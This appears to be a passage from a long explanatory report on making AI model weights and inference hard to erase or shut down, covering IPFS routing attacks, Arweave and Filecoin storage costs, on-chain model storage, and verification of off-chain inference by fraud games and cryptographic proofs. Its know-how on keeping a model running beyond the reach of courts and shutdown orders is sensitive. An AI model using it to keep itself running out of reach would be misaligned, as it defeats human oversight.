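Matter and Tran study an attacker who controls part of the internet. The internet consists of more than 77,000 separately run networks, which announce to each other which addresses they can reach and do not fully check each other's announcements. A hostile network can drop the traffic that passes through it. It can also attract traffic that would have gone elsewhere by falsely announcing that it is the route to someone else's addresses, which is called hijacking.

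In July 2025, Matter and Tran collected three sets of 1,000 CIDs that IPFS users were requesting, and located the known copies and provider records. They then simulated attacks by each of the 100 best-connected networks, treating the 16,107 server nodes as readers. For more than 75 per cent of the CIDs, a single hostile network could block over 57 per cent of readers. It could block all readers for only 0.5 to 8 per cent of the CIDs, depending on the set.

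Most of this power came from hijacking. A network that dropped only the traffic already passing through it could block fewer than 20 per cent of readers for most files. The attacker's position also made a large difference. The strongest network blocked an average of 67 per cent of reader-file pairs, while most of the 100 networks blocked about 30 per cent.

Pinning a file on more nodes makes it harder to block. With about 80 randomly chosen nodes, the best-placed attacker could block only about 20 per cent of readers, and adding more nodes made little difference. For the 500-gigabyte model, 80 copies would take up 40 terabytes. Matter and Tran suggest that users could pin each other's files in exchange, but the model's publisher would then have to store 40 terabytes of other people's files. They leave open how to catch participants who cheat.

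Choosing hosts carefully seems to be cheaper. Owners of internet addresses can register them so that false announcements are much easier to reject. Matter and Tran tested 1,000 CIDs from each of three public collections, including copies of Wikipedia, and the simulated attack blocked no readers. All three collections had copies in the same well-protected network. This protects them very well against hijacking, but if the other copies disappeared, the collections would depend on one hosting company, which a court can order to remove them.

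A simulation cannot show how the rest of the internet would react. Engineers at other networks would see the hijacks and start to reject the false announcements, perhaps within hours. Matter and Tran therefore describe their results as an upper bound, unless governments made the blocking lawful. The simulation also gives a gateway with millions of users the same weight as a server that nobody uses, and it leaves out client nodes. Its percentages are of server nodes, and could be far too high or far too low as estimates of how many people would lose access to a model.

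### Erasure, service shutdown and suppression on IPFS

An authority could try to erase a model by looking up its providers and ordering them, or their hosts, to delete it. This might work if the model had only a few providers, all in cooperative countries. But it would miss any copies that had not been announced, and the owner of any such copy could later make the model available again under the same CID. Erasing a model is therefore about as hard as it would be without IPFS. Most models are at greater risk of disappearing through neglect, because IPFS does not ensure that anyone keeps a copy.

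Problems on IPFS have a limited effect on a running service, because each machine downloads the weights once and can then answer questions for months without contacting IPFS again. Hiding the CID would mainly stop new machines from joining and prevent machines that had lost their copy from replacing it. The service would then shrink as machines dropped out, unless the operators had kept spare copies. In that case, they could send the weights to new machines directly, and users might never notice the attack.

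Suppression is much easier. Someone with a few dollars can hide a little-used model from the index, a gateway operator can refuse to serve it, and a government can block the gateways. Running your own node avoids the last two obstacles, but few people do it, and a government that controls every network path out of its country can block those connections too. Matter and Tran acknowledge that IPFS offers no direct protection in that case. Users would need a virtual private network or Tor to reach the providers, and many would give up first.

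## Paying for permanent storage: Arweave, Filecoin and the chain itself

IPFS pays nobody to keep a file. Arweave, a blockchain built for storage, charges users once, at upload, and pays people called miners to store the file from then on. Filecoin sells storage for a fixed period. A developer could also put a model's weights inside a smart contract, where every full node of the blockchain would have to keep them. These options differ greatly in price and in who can refuse to hold the data.

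### One payment and an endowment

Arweave users pay in the network's own token, AR. About 5 per cent of the payment goes to miners immediately, according to Permaweb Journal, a publication hosted by the Arweave-based project AR.IO. The rest goes into a pool called the endowment, which can pay miners in later years.

A single payment can cover storage for ever only if storage keeps getting cheaper. Suppose that storing a file for a year costs *c* today and that this cost falls by a fraction *d* every year. The total cost for all future years is then

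c + c(1 − d) + c(1 − d)² + … = c/d

Williams, Kedia and colleagues (2023) explain in *Arweave* that the network charges enough to store 20 copies for 200 years at present costs. That equals *c/d*, where *c* is the yearly cost and *d* is the rate at which it falls each year, if *d* is 0.005, or 0.5 per cent. After the first year's bill, the endowment can pay for 199 years at the old price, which is enough for 200 years at a price 0.5 per cent lower.

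Williams and colleagues estimate that storage costs fell by an average of 38.5 per cent a year over the past 50 years. If they kept falling at that rate, a payment worth 2.6 years of storage would cover storage for ever. Arweave collects about 77 times that amount.

The trend may not continue. DSHR's Blog (2017), which covers the economics of long-term storage, reports that in early 2011 many people treated annual price falls of 30 to 40 per cent as inevitable. That October, floods in Thailand destroyed 40 per cent of the world's disk-making capacity and prices jumped. In the blog's model, which includes interest earned on the endowment, the endowment required grows rapidly once the annual fall drops below about 20 per cent. The simple formula follows a similar pattern, requiring 5 years' worth of costs at 20 per cent, 20 years' worth at 5 per cent and 100 years' worth at 1 per cent. Arweave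 assumes an annual fall of 0.5 per cent, which is cautious by comparison.

### How miners prove they still hold old data

Arweave pays miners through a lottery they can win only by producing old data on demand. *Arweave*, an earlier paper by Williams, Diordiiev and colleagues, describes the original design, in which every new block depended on one randomly chosen old block. A miner who didn't have the old block couldn't make the new one.

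The current system cuts every upload into 256-kibibyte chunks and adds them to one continuous dataset. A miner then encrypts each chunk using a key derived from the miner's own address, a step called packing. Packing is deliberately slow, so that storing a packed chunk is cheaper than repacking it whenever the network requests it. Williams and colleagues estimated in 2023 that packing on demand cost about 19 times as much as storing packed chunks. This cost difference stops a miner from keeping one copy and claiming rewards for several.

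About once a second, a computation that nobody can speed up by adding processors produces new random positions in the dataset. For each 3.6-terabyte section that a miner holds, the miner can try 400 chunks from that section and up to 400 from the whole dataset. Each try produces a hash, and if the hash is high enough, the miner can add the next block and collect the reward. The network adjusts the threshold so that a miner succeeds every two minutes on average.

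Miners with more data get more tries, so their rate of success shows how much they store. Williams and colleagues give the example of a miner who claims to hold 20 copies but has only 19. With the threshold set for 20 copies, this miner would succeed every 126.3 seconds on average instead of every 120. The chance of averaging 120 seconds over two weeks with only 19 copies is less than three in ten million.

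This is strong evidence of how much data miners hold, but weak evidence that they hold any particular file. According to Arweave's *Getting Started*, a guide for miners, the whole dataset was 373 terabytes in November 2025, so a 500-gigabyte model would be about 0.13 per cent of it. Under the reward formula in the 2023 paper, a miner who left the model out would lose only about 0.2 per cent of the available tries. If every miner left it out, blocks would keep appearing at almost the same rate.

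Arweave's original design gave miners a reason to keep rare data. All miners needed the same earlier block at the same time, so if few had stored it, those few faced less competition. In the 2023 design, the positions each miner must read in the stored data depend on that miner's address, which seems to remove this advantage.

### What a large model costs

In July 2025, Permaweb Journal put the price of Arweave storage at about $16,000 per terabyte. Storing the 500-gigabyte model would cost about $8,000, or $2 per copy per year if spread over 20 copies and 200 years. Amazon's cloud storage, at $23 per terabyte a month, would cost $138 a year for the same model, so the Arweave payment would cover about 58 years of storage with Amazon.

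The price in dollars changes with the token's exchange rate, because the protocol calculates its fee in AR from what miners earned over the previous six weeks. In April 2024 ArDrive, a service for storing files on Arweave, charged around $25 per gigabyte, so storing the model would have cost $12,500. Upload services such as AR.IO's Turbo also deduct a fee from each payment. Turbo's fee varies, but at 35 per cent, the rate in the worked example in AR.IO's *Paying for Uploads*, $8,000 of storage would cost about $12,300. Turbo accepts cards and several cryptocurrencies, and a program can pay for an upload without a person opening an account.

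A small company or a group of enthusiasts could afford any of these prices, so a government that wanted to keep a model off Arweave could not rely on cost to deter people.

### If costs stop falling or the token collapses

If storage costs never fell again, the payment would cover 200 years of storage. If they rose by 2 per cent a year, it would cover about 81 years. Both periods are far longer than anyone is likely to want today's models, so the assumption about storage costs is not the main weakness.

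The token is a bigger risk, because the endowment holds AR and miners pay for disks and electricity in ordinary money. Token Terminal's *Arweave (AR)* gives the token's highest price as $89.24. By 5 September 2026 it was about $2.82, according to Ryder (2026), in *Arweave (AR) Self Reported Market Cap Hits $184,787,005.20 trillion*. (The headline overstates the token's total value by a factor of a trillion, but the price per token is plausible.)

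Suppose somebody paid for exactly 200 years of storage when the token's price was at its peak. At the September price, the same tokens would cover only about 6.3 years if storage costs stayed the same. They would still last for ever if those costs fell by at least 16 per cent a year, which is less than half the historical average decline. The example is somewhat too pessimistic about uploads made during a sudden rise in the token's price, because the six-week average lags behind the market, so those users probably overpaid in dollars.

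The endowment, which is meant to pay for storage in the distant future, is untested. The protocol draws on it only when newly issued tokens and current fees fall short of the estimated cost of 20 copies. According to Permaweb Journal, this had not happened in nearly seven years. The journal counts this as a strength, since unspent tokens make the remaining supply scarcer, but it also means that miners had been paid only from new tokens and fees.

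If the token's price fell, miners would immediately earn less and some would leave. The rest would share the same number of tokens, so each would earn more tokens per copy, and the network might survive with fewer copies. But if the token became worthless, the mining rewards would be worth nothing, and the model would depend on volunteers to store it, as it does on IPFS.

### What "permanent" leaves open

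Paying for permanent storage does not oblige any particular miner to keep a file. Arweave's *Protocol* calls this principle voluntarism, meaning that each participant chooses what to store and serve. Arweave's node software accepts a blacklist of unwanted files and can fetch updates to it from a remote server. Arweave's *Transaction Blacklist* advises miners to use a content policy to protect themselves from material that may be illegal in their country. It also offers the Arweave team's ready-made filter for sexual and similar content.

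If nearly all miners subscribed to the same blocklist, its maintainer could get a model dropped from most disks by adding a single entry. But any miner who ignored the list could keep the model available. Arweave's default also favours survival more than pinning on IPFS does, because a miner who wants a complete dataset has to deliberately exclude a file.

The number of independent miners matters more than the number of copies. The lottery measures how many copies exist, but one person can hold several under different addresses. Mining also takes a lot of equipment and time. The guide for miners describes a machine with sixteen 16-terabyte disks that holds 64 of the dataset's 103 sections, so a complete copy needs at least two machines. Downloading the dataset takes more than 34 days at one gigabit per second. Most miners coordinate several machines, and those with partial copies can join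 pools.

DEXTools' *What Is Arweave?* says that dozens of independent miners hold complete copies, but gives no source. Arweave's own measurements can't show whether those miners are spread across many countries or concentrated in a couple of data centres.

Most users reach Arweave through gateways, as they do with IPFS. AR.IO's *Content Moderation* states that each gateway in its network may block any file, name or address. According to another version of the page, overly restrictive policies may reduce a gateway's chances of earning rewards, which gives operators a mild incentive not to block much. Here too, blocking by gateways would make a model harder to reach but would not erase it.

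According to the same documentation, complete removal from Arweave is "a practical impossibility". That is probably true of a well-known model that a miner in some country wants to keep, but it is an overstatement for an obscure one, because the protocol cannot guarantee that anyone holds a given file.

### Filecoin's fixed terms

Protocol Labs, the company behind IPFS, also created Filecoin. A customer and a storage provider agree on a price and a period, typically months or a few years, and the blockchain records the deal. The provider locks up some of Filecoin's token as collateral and must regularly prove that it still has the data. A provider that fails to do so, or ends the deal early, loses part of the collateral.

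The penalty gives providers a good reason to be careful, but it does not restore a lost file. Permaweb Journal, which favours Arweave, points out that redundancy on Filecoin is optional. A customer who wants ten copies has to arrange and pay for all of them.

Filecoin deals also have to be renewed, unlike storage on Arweave, so an authority could wait for a deal to end and press the provider not to sign another. The publisher would then need to find a different provider before the first one deleted the file. A smart contract can hold a budget and offer new deals automatically, but somebody has to refill the budget and a provider still has to accept.

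For an AI model, a fixed term may still be good enough. Walrus, a newer network that also sells storage for up to about two years at a time, charged $257 per terabyte for two years in July 2025, according to Permaweb Journal. A foundation was covering 80 per cent of the true cost. Without the subsidy, storing a 500-gigabyte model would cost about $640 for two years, so the $8,000 charged by Arweave would pay for about 25 years on Walrus. The extra money spent on Arweave mainly removes the need to renew.

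### Putting the weights in an Ethereum contract

Unlike Arweave miners, Ethereum nodes can't choose which data to store. Nodes use a contract's code to check new transactions, so a node that deleted it could no longer verify everything on the chain. Xiong, Wang and colleagues note in *Toxic Ink on Immutable Paper* (2025) that Ethereum's protocol has no content moderation, although the parties that assemble blocks could filter what goes in. Erasing weights already stored in a contract would mean changing or abandoning the chain.

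The obstacle is the price. Ethereum has long charged 200 gas for each byte of contract code. A model with seven billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 3.5 gigabytes, so storing it would need

3.5 × 10⁹ bytes × 200 gas per byte = 7 × 10¹¹ gas

In November 2025, Ethereum's validators raised the block limit to 60 million gas. At that limit, the model would fill about 11,700 blocks, using all of Ethereum's capacity for about 39 hours at one block every 12 seconds. A limit of 200 million gas would reduce this to just under 12 hours. At 60 million gas, the 500-gigabyte model would take about 231 days.

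The true figure is roughly a tenth higher, because the uploader also pays to send the data and create the contracts. Ethereum introduced a limit of 24,576 bytes per contract in 2016, so the weights would take up about 142,000 contracts.

Nobody could buy 39 hours of consecutive blocks at a normal price, because Ethereum raises its base fee by up to 12.5 per cent after each full block. After 100 full blocks, the fee would be about 130,000 times higher. An uploader could instead use 1 per cent of capacity for about 162 days. At a fee of one gwei (a billionth of an ether) per unit of gas, storage alone would cost 700 ether, or $2.1 million at an assumed $3,000 per ether. Arweave would store the same 3.5 gigabytes for about $56 at its July 2025 price.

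Ethereum also sells much cheaper space, called blobs, but nodes delete these after about 18 days. Even a model stored entirely in contract code would need a machine off the chain to run it.

### POKEBALL: a model in 1,024 bytes?

*POKEBALL* (Stephenson, 2026), a preprint from April 2026, seems to offer a way round the cost. It reports the first language model that people can reconstruct from data in a smart contract. The model is TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters and takes up 637 megabytes in the quantised version used. The contract is on Aleph Zero, a small blockchain, and contains a 1,024-byte "seed" of 256 numbers, a few descriptions, and the hashes of the seed and the original model file.

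Stephenson's method relies on a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the weights of another network. This one has about 1.3 million parameters and turns the seed into a list of 256 new numbers, *f*. TinyLlama's weights are divided into 363 blocks, called tensors. To fill tensor *i*, which has *nᵢ* weights, the method repeats *f* as often as necessary, multiplies every number by *αᵢ* and adds *βᵢ*:

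ŵᵢ = tile(f, nᵢ) · αᵢ + βᵢ

The contract does not contain the hypernetwork's trained parameters or the values of *α* and *β*, so someone who had only the contract and the public architecture could not carry out the reconstruction. Stephenson writes that the seed and the architecture are enough to specify the model approximately, but an architecture gives only the arrangement of a network's layers, not the values learned in training.

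The missing values take up about 5 megabytes at four bytes each, roughly 5,000 times as much as the seed. They would have to come from an ordinary website, a storage network or somebody's disk. If every copy disappeared, the seed would be useless. Including them reduces the compression from the reported 654,296-fold to about 120-fold.

Even with all the missing values, the method could not produce a working TinyLlama. It would have to replace 1.1 billion weights with 982 numbers, made up of the 256 in the list *f* and the 363 pairs of *α* and *β*. Repeating *f* to fill TinyLlama's final matrix row by row would also make all the rows identical, because each row has 2,048 weights, which is eight times the length of *f*. Each row is used to score one token, a word or part of a word, that could come next. Every token would therefore get the same score, and the model would have no basis for choosing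 between them.

Stephenson acknowledges that the reconstruction loses information and may not match the original's quality, but reports no test of the reconstructed model. The procedure's last step checks whether the reconstructed model's hash is approximately equal to the original's. But hashes can't match approximately, so a lossy copy would fail the check.

The contract preserves the original file's hash, which people can use to check a copy of TinyLlama they find elsewhere. A CID on IPFS serves much the same purpose. TinyLlama itself will survive as long as people keep ordinary copies, whatever happens to the contract.

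Aleph Zero was also an odd choice for permanent storage. Five months before Stephenson's contract appeared, Aleph Zero's *Q4 Update* (2025) described efforts to put the chain into a "hibernation mode" to save money while its community decided what to do next. The foundation behind the chain was pursuing a legal claim against Cardinal Cryptography, the company that had developed it. The foundation had already closed a second blockchain that year, after an announcement on 8 July gave users until 31 August to withdraw their funds (Aleph Zero, 2025).

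## Running a model inside a smart contract, and checking work done outside it

Permanent storage preserves a model's weights but does not run them. If a smart contract ran the model, the model would be as hard to stop as the contract itself, as AVC's story about the illegal reading teacher assumes. On Ethereum this is far too slow for anything the size of a chatbot, because the feature that makes contracts hard to stop also makes them expensive to run.

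### Every node repeats the work

A smart contract runs only when somebody sends a transaction calling it. On Ethereum, one validator puts the transaction in a block, runs the code and publishes the block with a hash of the resulting accounts and contract data. The other validators run the same code on the same input and reject the block if they get a different hash.

No single machine is therefore essential. If police seized a thousand nodes, the remaining ones would still have the code and data, and the next validator could run the contract as before. In practice, some chains are more reliable than others. Allen and colleagues note that Bitcoin has had no major outage for well over a decade, while some other chains have had several.

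Even when nobody can change a contract, developers can change the rules of the chain it runs on. Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, changes what some operations cost. In autumn 2026 the security firm ChainSecurity found a few existing projects that the new prices would make vulnerable. According to the Ethereum Foundation (2026), developers postponed the upgrade to investigate, then decided to go ahead without changing it.

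This repetition makes computing on a chain expensive. Allen and colleagues estimate that it costs several orders of magnitude more than cloud computing, and describe the cost of running large machine-learning tasks inside contracts as prohibitive.

### One word on Ethereum

A rough count shows the scale of the problem. To produce one token of text, a model with seven billion parameters does about seven billion multiplications and as many additions. Ethereum charges 5 gas for a multiplication and 3 for an addition, so one token needs

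7 × 10⁹ × 8 gas = 5.6 × 10¹⁰ gas

At 60 million gas per block, that fills about 933 blocks. Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so the model would use all of its capacity for 3.1 hours to produce one token, and for about 65 days to write a 500-token answer. At the prices assumed earlier for storage (one gwei per unit of gas and $3,000 per ether), each token would cost $168,000.

The block gas limit rose from 45 million to 60 million in November 2025, according to The Block's *Ethereum raises block gas limit to 60M*. Beiko (2026), in *Soldøgn Interop Recap*, writes that developers have agreed on at least 200 million after the Glamsterdam upgrade. A limit of 200 million would cut the time per token to 56 minutes. By early December 2026 the upgrade was still on test networks, one of which was due to move to the 200 million limit on 15 December.

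The count leaves out the gas needed to load each weight, unpack it from its 4-bit form and keep track of the contract's place in the calculation. Ethereum also caps a single transaction at about 16.8 million gas, so one token would need more than 3,300 transactions, with intermediate results saved between them. On the other hand, Ethereum's numbers are 256 bits wide, so a clever programmer might fit ten or so small multiplications into one. The estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, but running a chatbot this way would still be infeasible.

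The owner of any node can run contract code locally for free, without sending a transaction. But other nodes don't repeat the work, so execution is no longer replicated. The model is running on one person's computer, in an unusually inefficient programming environment, and that person can switch it off.

### Chains built for heavier computation

Some projects support larger programs by having fewer machines repeat them, but these projects are still exceptions. *AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) compares ten projects and lists only Cortex as running its models on the chain. The other nine do all or most of their computing off the chain.

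The Internet Computer, DFINITY's blockchain, divides its nodes into groups called subnets, and each contract runs only on the nodes in its subnet. A standard subnet has 13 nodes. The network's governing DAO must approve node operators and also assigns machines to subnets. Developers have run language models with about half a billion parameters, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, inside these contracts. A single call can use up to 40 billion instructions. If each multiply-and-add took one instruction, a call could produce about 80 tokens from the half-billion-parameter model, but fewer than six from a model with seven billion parameters.

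A subnet of thirteen nodes is much easier to stop than a network of thousands. It can tolerate failures in fewer than a third of its nodes, so it keeps running if four fail and halts if five do, at least until the DAO replaces them. To stop a model on such a subnet, an authority would have to reach five operators, who are approved and identifiable.

For larger models such as Llama 3.1 8B, DFINITY offers a service that keeps a queue of prompts in a contract. Separate servers called AI workers collect the prompts, run the model and send back answers. Applications on the chain can use the service as if it were another contract, but the model stops running if the AI workers shut down. Eternal AI uses essentially the same design.

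AO, a computing system built on Arweave, goes further in separating storage from computation. Arweave stores the messages sent to a program, and machines called compute units work out the result when a user requests it. One compute unit is enough, although a cautious user can query several and compare their answers. In June 2024 the project showed Llama 3 running this way, a much larger model than the Internet Computer's contracts could hold. If the weights are also stored on Arweave, anyone could reconstruct the answers later from the saved messages. But nobody is obliged to run the computation, so a user who wants an answer today needs a compute unit whose operator is willing to do it.

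These systems differ mainly in how many machines repeat the calculation. More repetition makes the program harder to stop, but it also means that only smaller models are affordable. For models of the size people want to use, usually only one machine does the calculation.

### Accepting an answer unless someone objects

If a single outside machine runs the model, the contract needs a way to check that the answer is genuine, because the machine's owner could save money by running a smaller model or making up an answer. Allen and colleagues describe several remedies. One is sealed hardware that signs its results, which requires trust in the hardware's maker. Another is the optimistic approach, in which the contract accepts an answer unless somebody challenges it in time.

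The machine's owner puts down a deposit, runs the model and posts the answer. For a fixed period, anyone with the weights can repeat the calculation, put down their own deposit and post a different answer. The contract can't settle the dispute by running the whole model, so it requires the two parties to find the exact step where their calculations diverge.

Each party has recorded the state of its computer's memory after every step, and submits one hash that commits it to the whole record. They then compare their states at the halfway point. If the states match, they search the second half for the disagreement; otherwise they search the first. They keep halving the remaining steps until they find one where they agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it. Seven billion steps take only 33 rounds, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. The contract then carries out the disputed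 step and takes the deposit of whoever was wrong.

Arbitrum and Optimism, two networks that handle transactions for Ethereum, use this kind of game for ordinary programs. It is harder to use for language models because of the record-keeping. To prove what was in memory at any step, each party keeps a tree of hashes over the whole memory and updates one branch at every write. For a model with 3.5 gigabytes of weights, stored in 32-byte pieces, each write means recomputing about 27 hashes, so a machine could spend far more time hashing than running the model.

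Newer designs avoid most of this by keeping coarser records. OPML, for example, divides the program into larger units and breaks a unit down into elementary instructions only if the parties disagree about it. Verde also uses large units, but its referee must be able to redo a whole matrix multiplication, so most smart contracts can't fill that role.

The optimistic approach also relies on somebody checking. Suppose that checking an answer costs *c*, a successful challenge pays *R*, and a fraction *q* of answers are false. Checking pays on average only if

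q × R > c

If a check costs one cent and a successful challenge pays $100, people who check for profit will lose money once fewer than one answer in 10,000 is false. If they stop checking, cheating becomes safer. Users with their own copy of the weights can check for other reasons, but anyone able to repeat the calculation could have run the model themselves.

### Why honest machines disagree

The halving game assumes that two honest machines always get the same result, but on GPUs they often don't. Computers normally store a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds off the rest, so the order in which they are added can change the total.

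Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again after rounding. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors, and different chips or software versions combine the parts in different orders.

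The differences are tiny, but a language model can magnify them. If two candidate words have almost equal scores, a rounding error can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), which studies the same game for training, finds that these differences make the game fail every time. Someone who does the work honestly on a different GPU could therefore lose their deposit.

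One solution is to fix the order of every addition, as Verde's software does, though this makes the computation somewhat slower. Another is to convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which has no such rounding differences. Eternal AI's design also needs a solution of this kind.

*TAO* (2025) instead allows small differences between machines' results. It sets an allowed error for each operation, such as a matrix multiplication, and narrows a dispute to the first operation where the difference is larger than allowed. It then checks that operation's result against a theoretical limit on rounding error. Where that limit is too loose, a committee votes using error ranges measured on real hardware. This approach lets people use ordinary GPUs at full speed, but an authority can put pressure on the committee.

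### Proving an answer mathematically

In the other main approach, the machine's owner proves that the stated model gave the stated answer without waiting for a challenge. Anyone can check the proof with much less work than running the model. Blockchain developers usually call these zero-knowledge proofs, though Allen and colleagues point out that the term strictly applies only to proofs that keep everything else hidden, such as the weights or the prompt.

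It may seem odd that checking can be so much cheaper than computing. A classic test for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows how this is possible. Suppose someone claims that *A* × *B* = *C*, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. Multiplying them by the ordinary method takes *n*³ multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers, *r*, and test whether

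A(Br) = Cr

This takes 3*n*² multiplications, which for *n* = 4,096 is about 50 million instead of 69 billion. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime near 2.1 billion, a false *C* has at most a one in 2.1 billion chance of passing.

Modern proof systems extend random tests like this to the whole model. The owner publishes a hash of the weights in advance and commits to the intermediate results of the calculation. The random numbers come from hashing those commitments, so the owner can't choose convenient ones. The checker needs the proof and the hash of the weights, but not the weights themselves.

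### How large and how fast

Proofs have recently become practical for models people might want to use. In 2024, the zkLLM system could handle a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves every step of a 32-billion-parameter model on one GPU, and compares it with zkLLM and with FlashProve, a system from Anthropic.

| System | Model | Text covered | GPU | Proving time |
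|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | Nvidia A100 | 803 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | 24 prompts of 1,024 tokens | Nvidia H100 | 223 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 16,384 tokens | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 seconds |

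The times are not directly comparable because the GPUs differ, and zkLLM and FlashProve also hide the weights. In addition, a FlashProve proof by default checks only the next token after each prompt, while a Sable proof covers the whole reply. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, but Solberg attributes part of the difference to the newer GPU.

Proving time depends heavily on the software and hardware. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that another system, DeepProve, took about 526 seconds on 32 threads of an ordinary processor to prove a run of GPT-2 Large on 16 tokens of text. GPT-2 Large dates from 2019 and has under a billion parameters.

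At $2.50 an hour for the GPU, Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. Running the model in Solberg's own software takes 1.86 seconds and costs about 0.13 cents, so the proof costs about 50 times as much. The proof also takes about 90 times as long as running the model on a faster conventional server. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports a similar overhead for FlashProve, at 71 to 93 times the time needed to process the prompt normally.

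Exactness also requires converting the model, which changes its output somewhat. Sable proves a whole-number version of Qwen2.5, so the owner must serve that version. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, its most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3 per cent higher. Whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. This is probably good enough for most users. But a provider who served the original model on ordinary GPU software could not produce the proof, because it applies to the converted model.

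### Getting the proof onto the chain

A contract that pays for proven answers must check the proofs or rely on someone else to check them. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is about 135 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. Every Ethereum validator would have to repeat that check, and validators have only 12 seconds per block. Even at 16 gas per byte, the lowest standard price for transaction data, the proof would fill 38 blocks at the current gas limit. A FlashProve proof, at about 18.8 megabytes, would fill five.

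The usual remedy is recursion, in which a second proof shows that someone checked the first correctly. The final proof can then be small enough for a contract. Solberg has built parts of this for Sable but not a complete system, and says the current proofs are suitable for auditors. Sable is also not zero-knowledge, so about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights. This is a serious defect if a company wants to keep its model secret, but it does not matter for weights that are already on Arweave.

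A newer problem with small proofs on Ethereum is the security of BN254, a mathematical curve that many of them rely on. Ethereum has had built-in operations for this curve for years (Sanso, 2025, *CVE-2025-30147*). On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254 "should now be treated as insecure", even against ordinary computers. Ethereum itself was not at risk, but the foundation advised users of Tornado Cash to withdraw their funds.

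If a contract pays for AI answers that come with BN254 proofs, someone who can forge a proof could collect fees for answers that no model produced. Immutability is a weakness here, because nobody can repair a contract that has no way to replace its proof system. Sable and FlashProve rely on hash functions instead of the BN254 curve, but developers have often wrapped such proofs in a final BN254 proof to shrink them for Ethereum, and they now need another way to shrink them.

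### Cheaper and weaker checks

Since full proofs are expensive, several groups check only part of the work. Song proposes letting a provider run a model normally, with ordinary floating-point arithmetic, and then prove randomly chosen pieces. If a fraction *σ* of the computation is bad, measured by cost, *k* random samples all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)ᵏ

If half the computation is bad, the chance that 105 samples all miss it is about one in 4 × 10³¹. The odds must be this extreme because a dishonest provider can discard unlucky attempts and start again, and Song's design allows for 2⁶⁴ tries. The default setting gives no guarantee when less than 50 per cent of the computation is bad, so a provider could skip just under half the work on every answer. Lowering this threshold to 10 per cent raises the total number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work of proving about 6.6-fold.

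*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a faster method. The machine's owner commits to every intermediate value, and the user checks a random path through the model. In a test with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM's proof took 388 seconds. Allen and colleagues say this kind of check works against an owner who swaps in a different model, but caution that it is not yet secure against one who fabricates the intermediate values.

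With an open model, a checker can also test some of the answers by rerunning the model. MATS, a research programme in AI safety, describes a method, Activation-DiFR, that compares compact fingerprints of a model's internal values. It needs only two output tokens to detect almost perfectly whether a provider has secretly cut the model's numbers to 4 bits. Song objects that such methods need a checker who has the weights, the full prompt and any random seed. Customers of a closed model don't have these, but all three can be available for a public model on a decentralised network.

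### Nobody has to compute the answer

All these methods check an answer after somebody has produced it. According to Song, a proof shows that the provider holds a valid record of the computation, but not which GPU did the work. The owner could have run the model in any country, so a proof is useful to a service that moves around to avoid shutdown.

A contract can reward a valid proof and confiscate the deposit of a machine owner who accepts a job and misses the deadline. But the penalty applies only to people who have put down a deposit. If owners withdraw their machines because of a court order, a fall in the token's price or a better offer from another customer, the contract can raise the fee or refund the user, but it cannot run a large model itself.

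Proofs do make it harder to censor a model secretly. Without them, an authority could press machine owners to replace the model with a censored version, and users might not notice. If the contract requires proof that the answer came from the original weights, owners who comply with the authority have to refuse the work openly, and users can look for someone else to run the model.

The requirement also reduces the number of people who can take part. Proving a 4,096-token answer with Sable took up to 37 gibibytes of GPU memory and 101 gibibytes of ordinary memory, and about 50 times as much GPU time as generating the answer. A network that requires such proofs needs far more computing power to serve the same number of users, and most gaming PC owners could not supply it.

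## The machines that run the model

A contract can offer a reward for an answer, but somebody has to supply the GPU that runs the model. The supplier might be a person with one computer, a group of volunteers who each hold part of the model, or a company that rents out machines by the hour.

### One owner, one computer

A computer's memory mainly determines which models it can run. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 27 billion parameters takes up 13.5 gigabytes. The computer also needs memory for a cache of intermediate results, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. A model of this size fits easily on a gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes. Hu and Rong give the example of a model this size running on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer.

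The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a single consumer graphics card has. Kimi-K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, so at 4 bits each its weights would fill sixteen RTX 5090s before counting any cache. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, at 765 gigabytes, would fill twenty-four. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has enough memory for either model but costs several hundred thousand dollars. Two Apple Mac Studio desktops with 512 gigabytes of memory each could hold Kimi-K2.5, and together they cost about $19,000 at 2025 prices.

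The processor has to read every weight it uses from memory for each token it produces. A Mac Mini with Apple's M4 Pro chip reads 273 gigabytes a second, so it can produce at most about 20 tokens a second with the 13.5-gigabyte model. An RTX 5090 could reach about 130. Kimi-K2.5 is faster than its size suggests because its mixture-of-experts design uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token.

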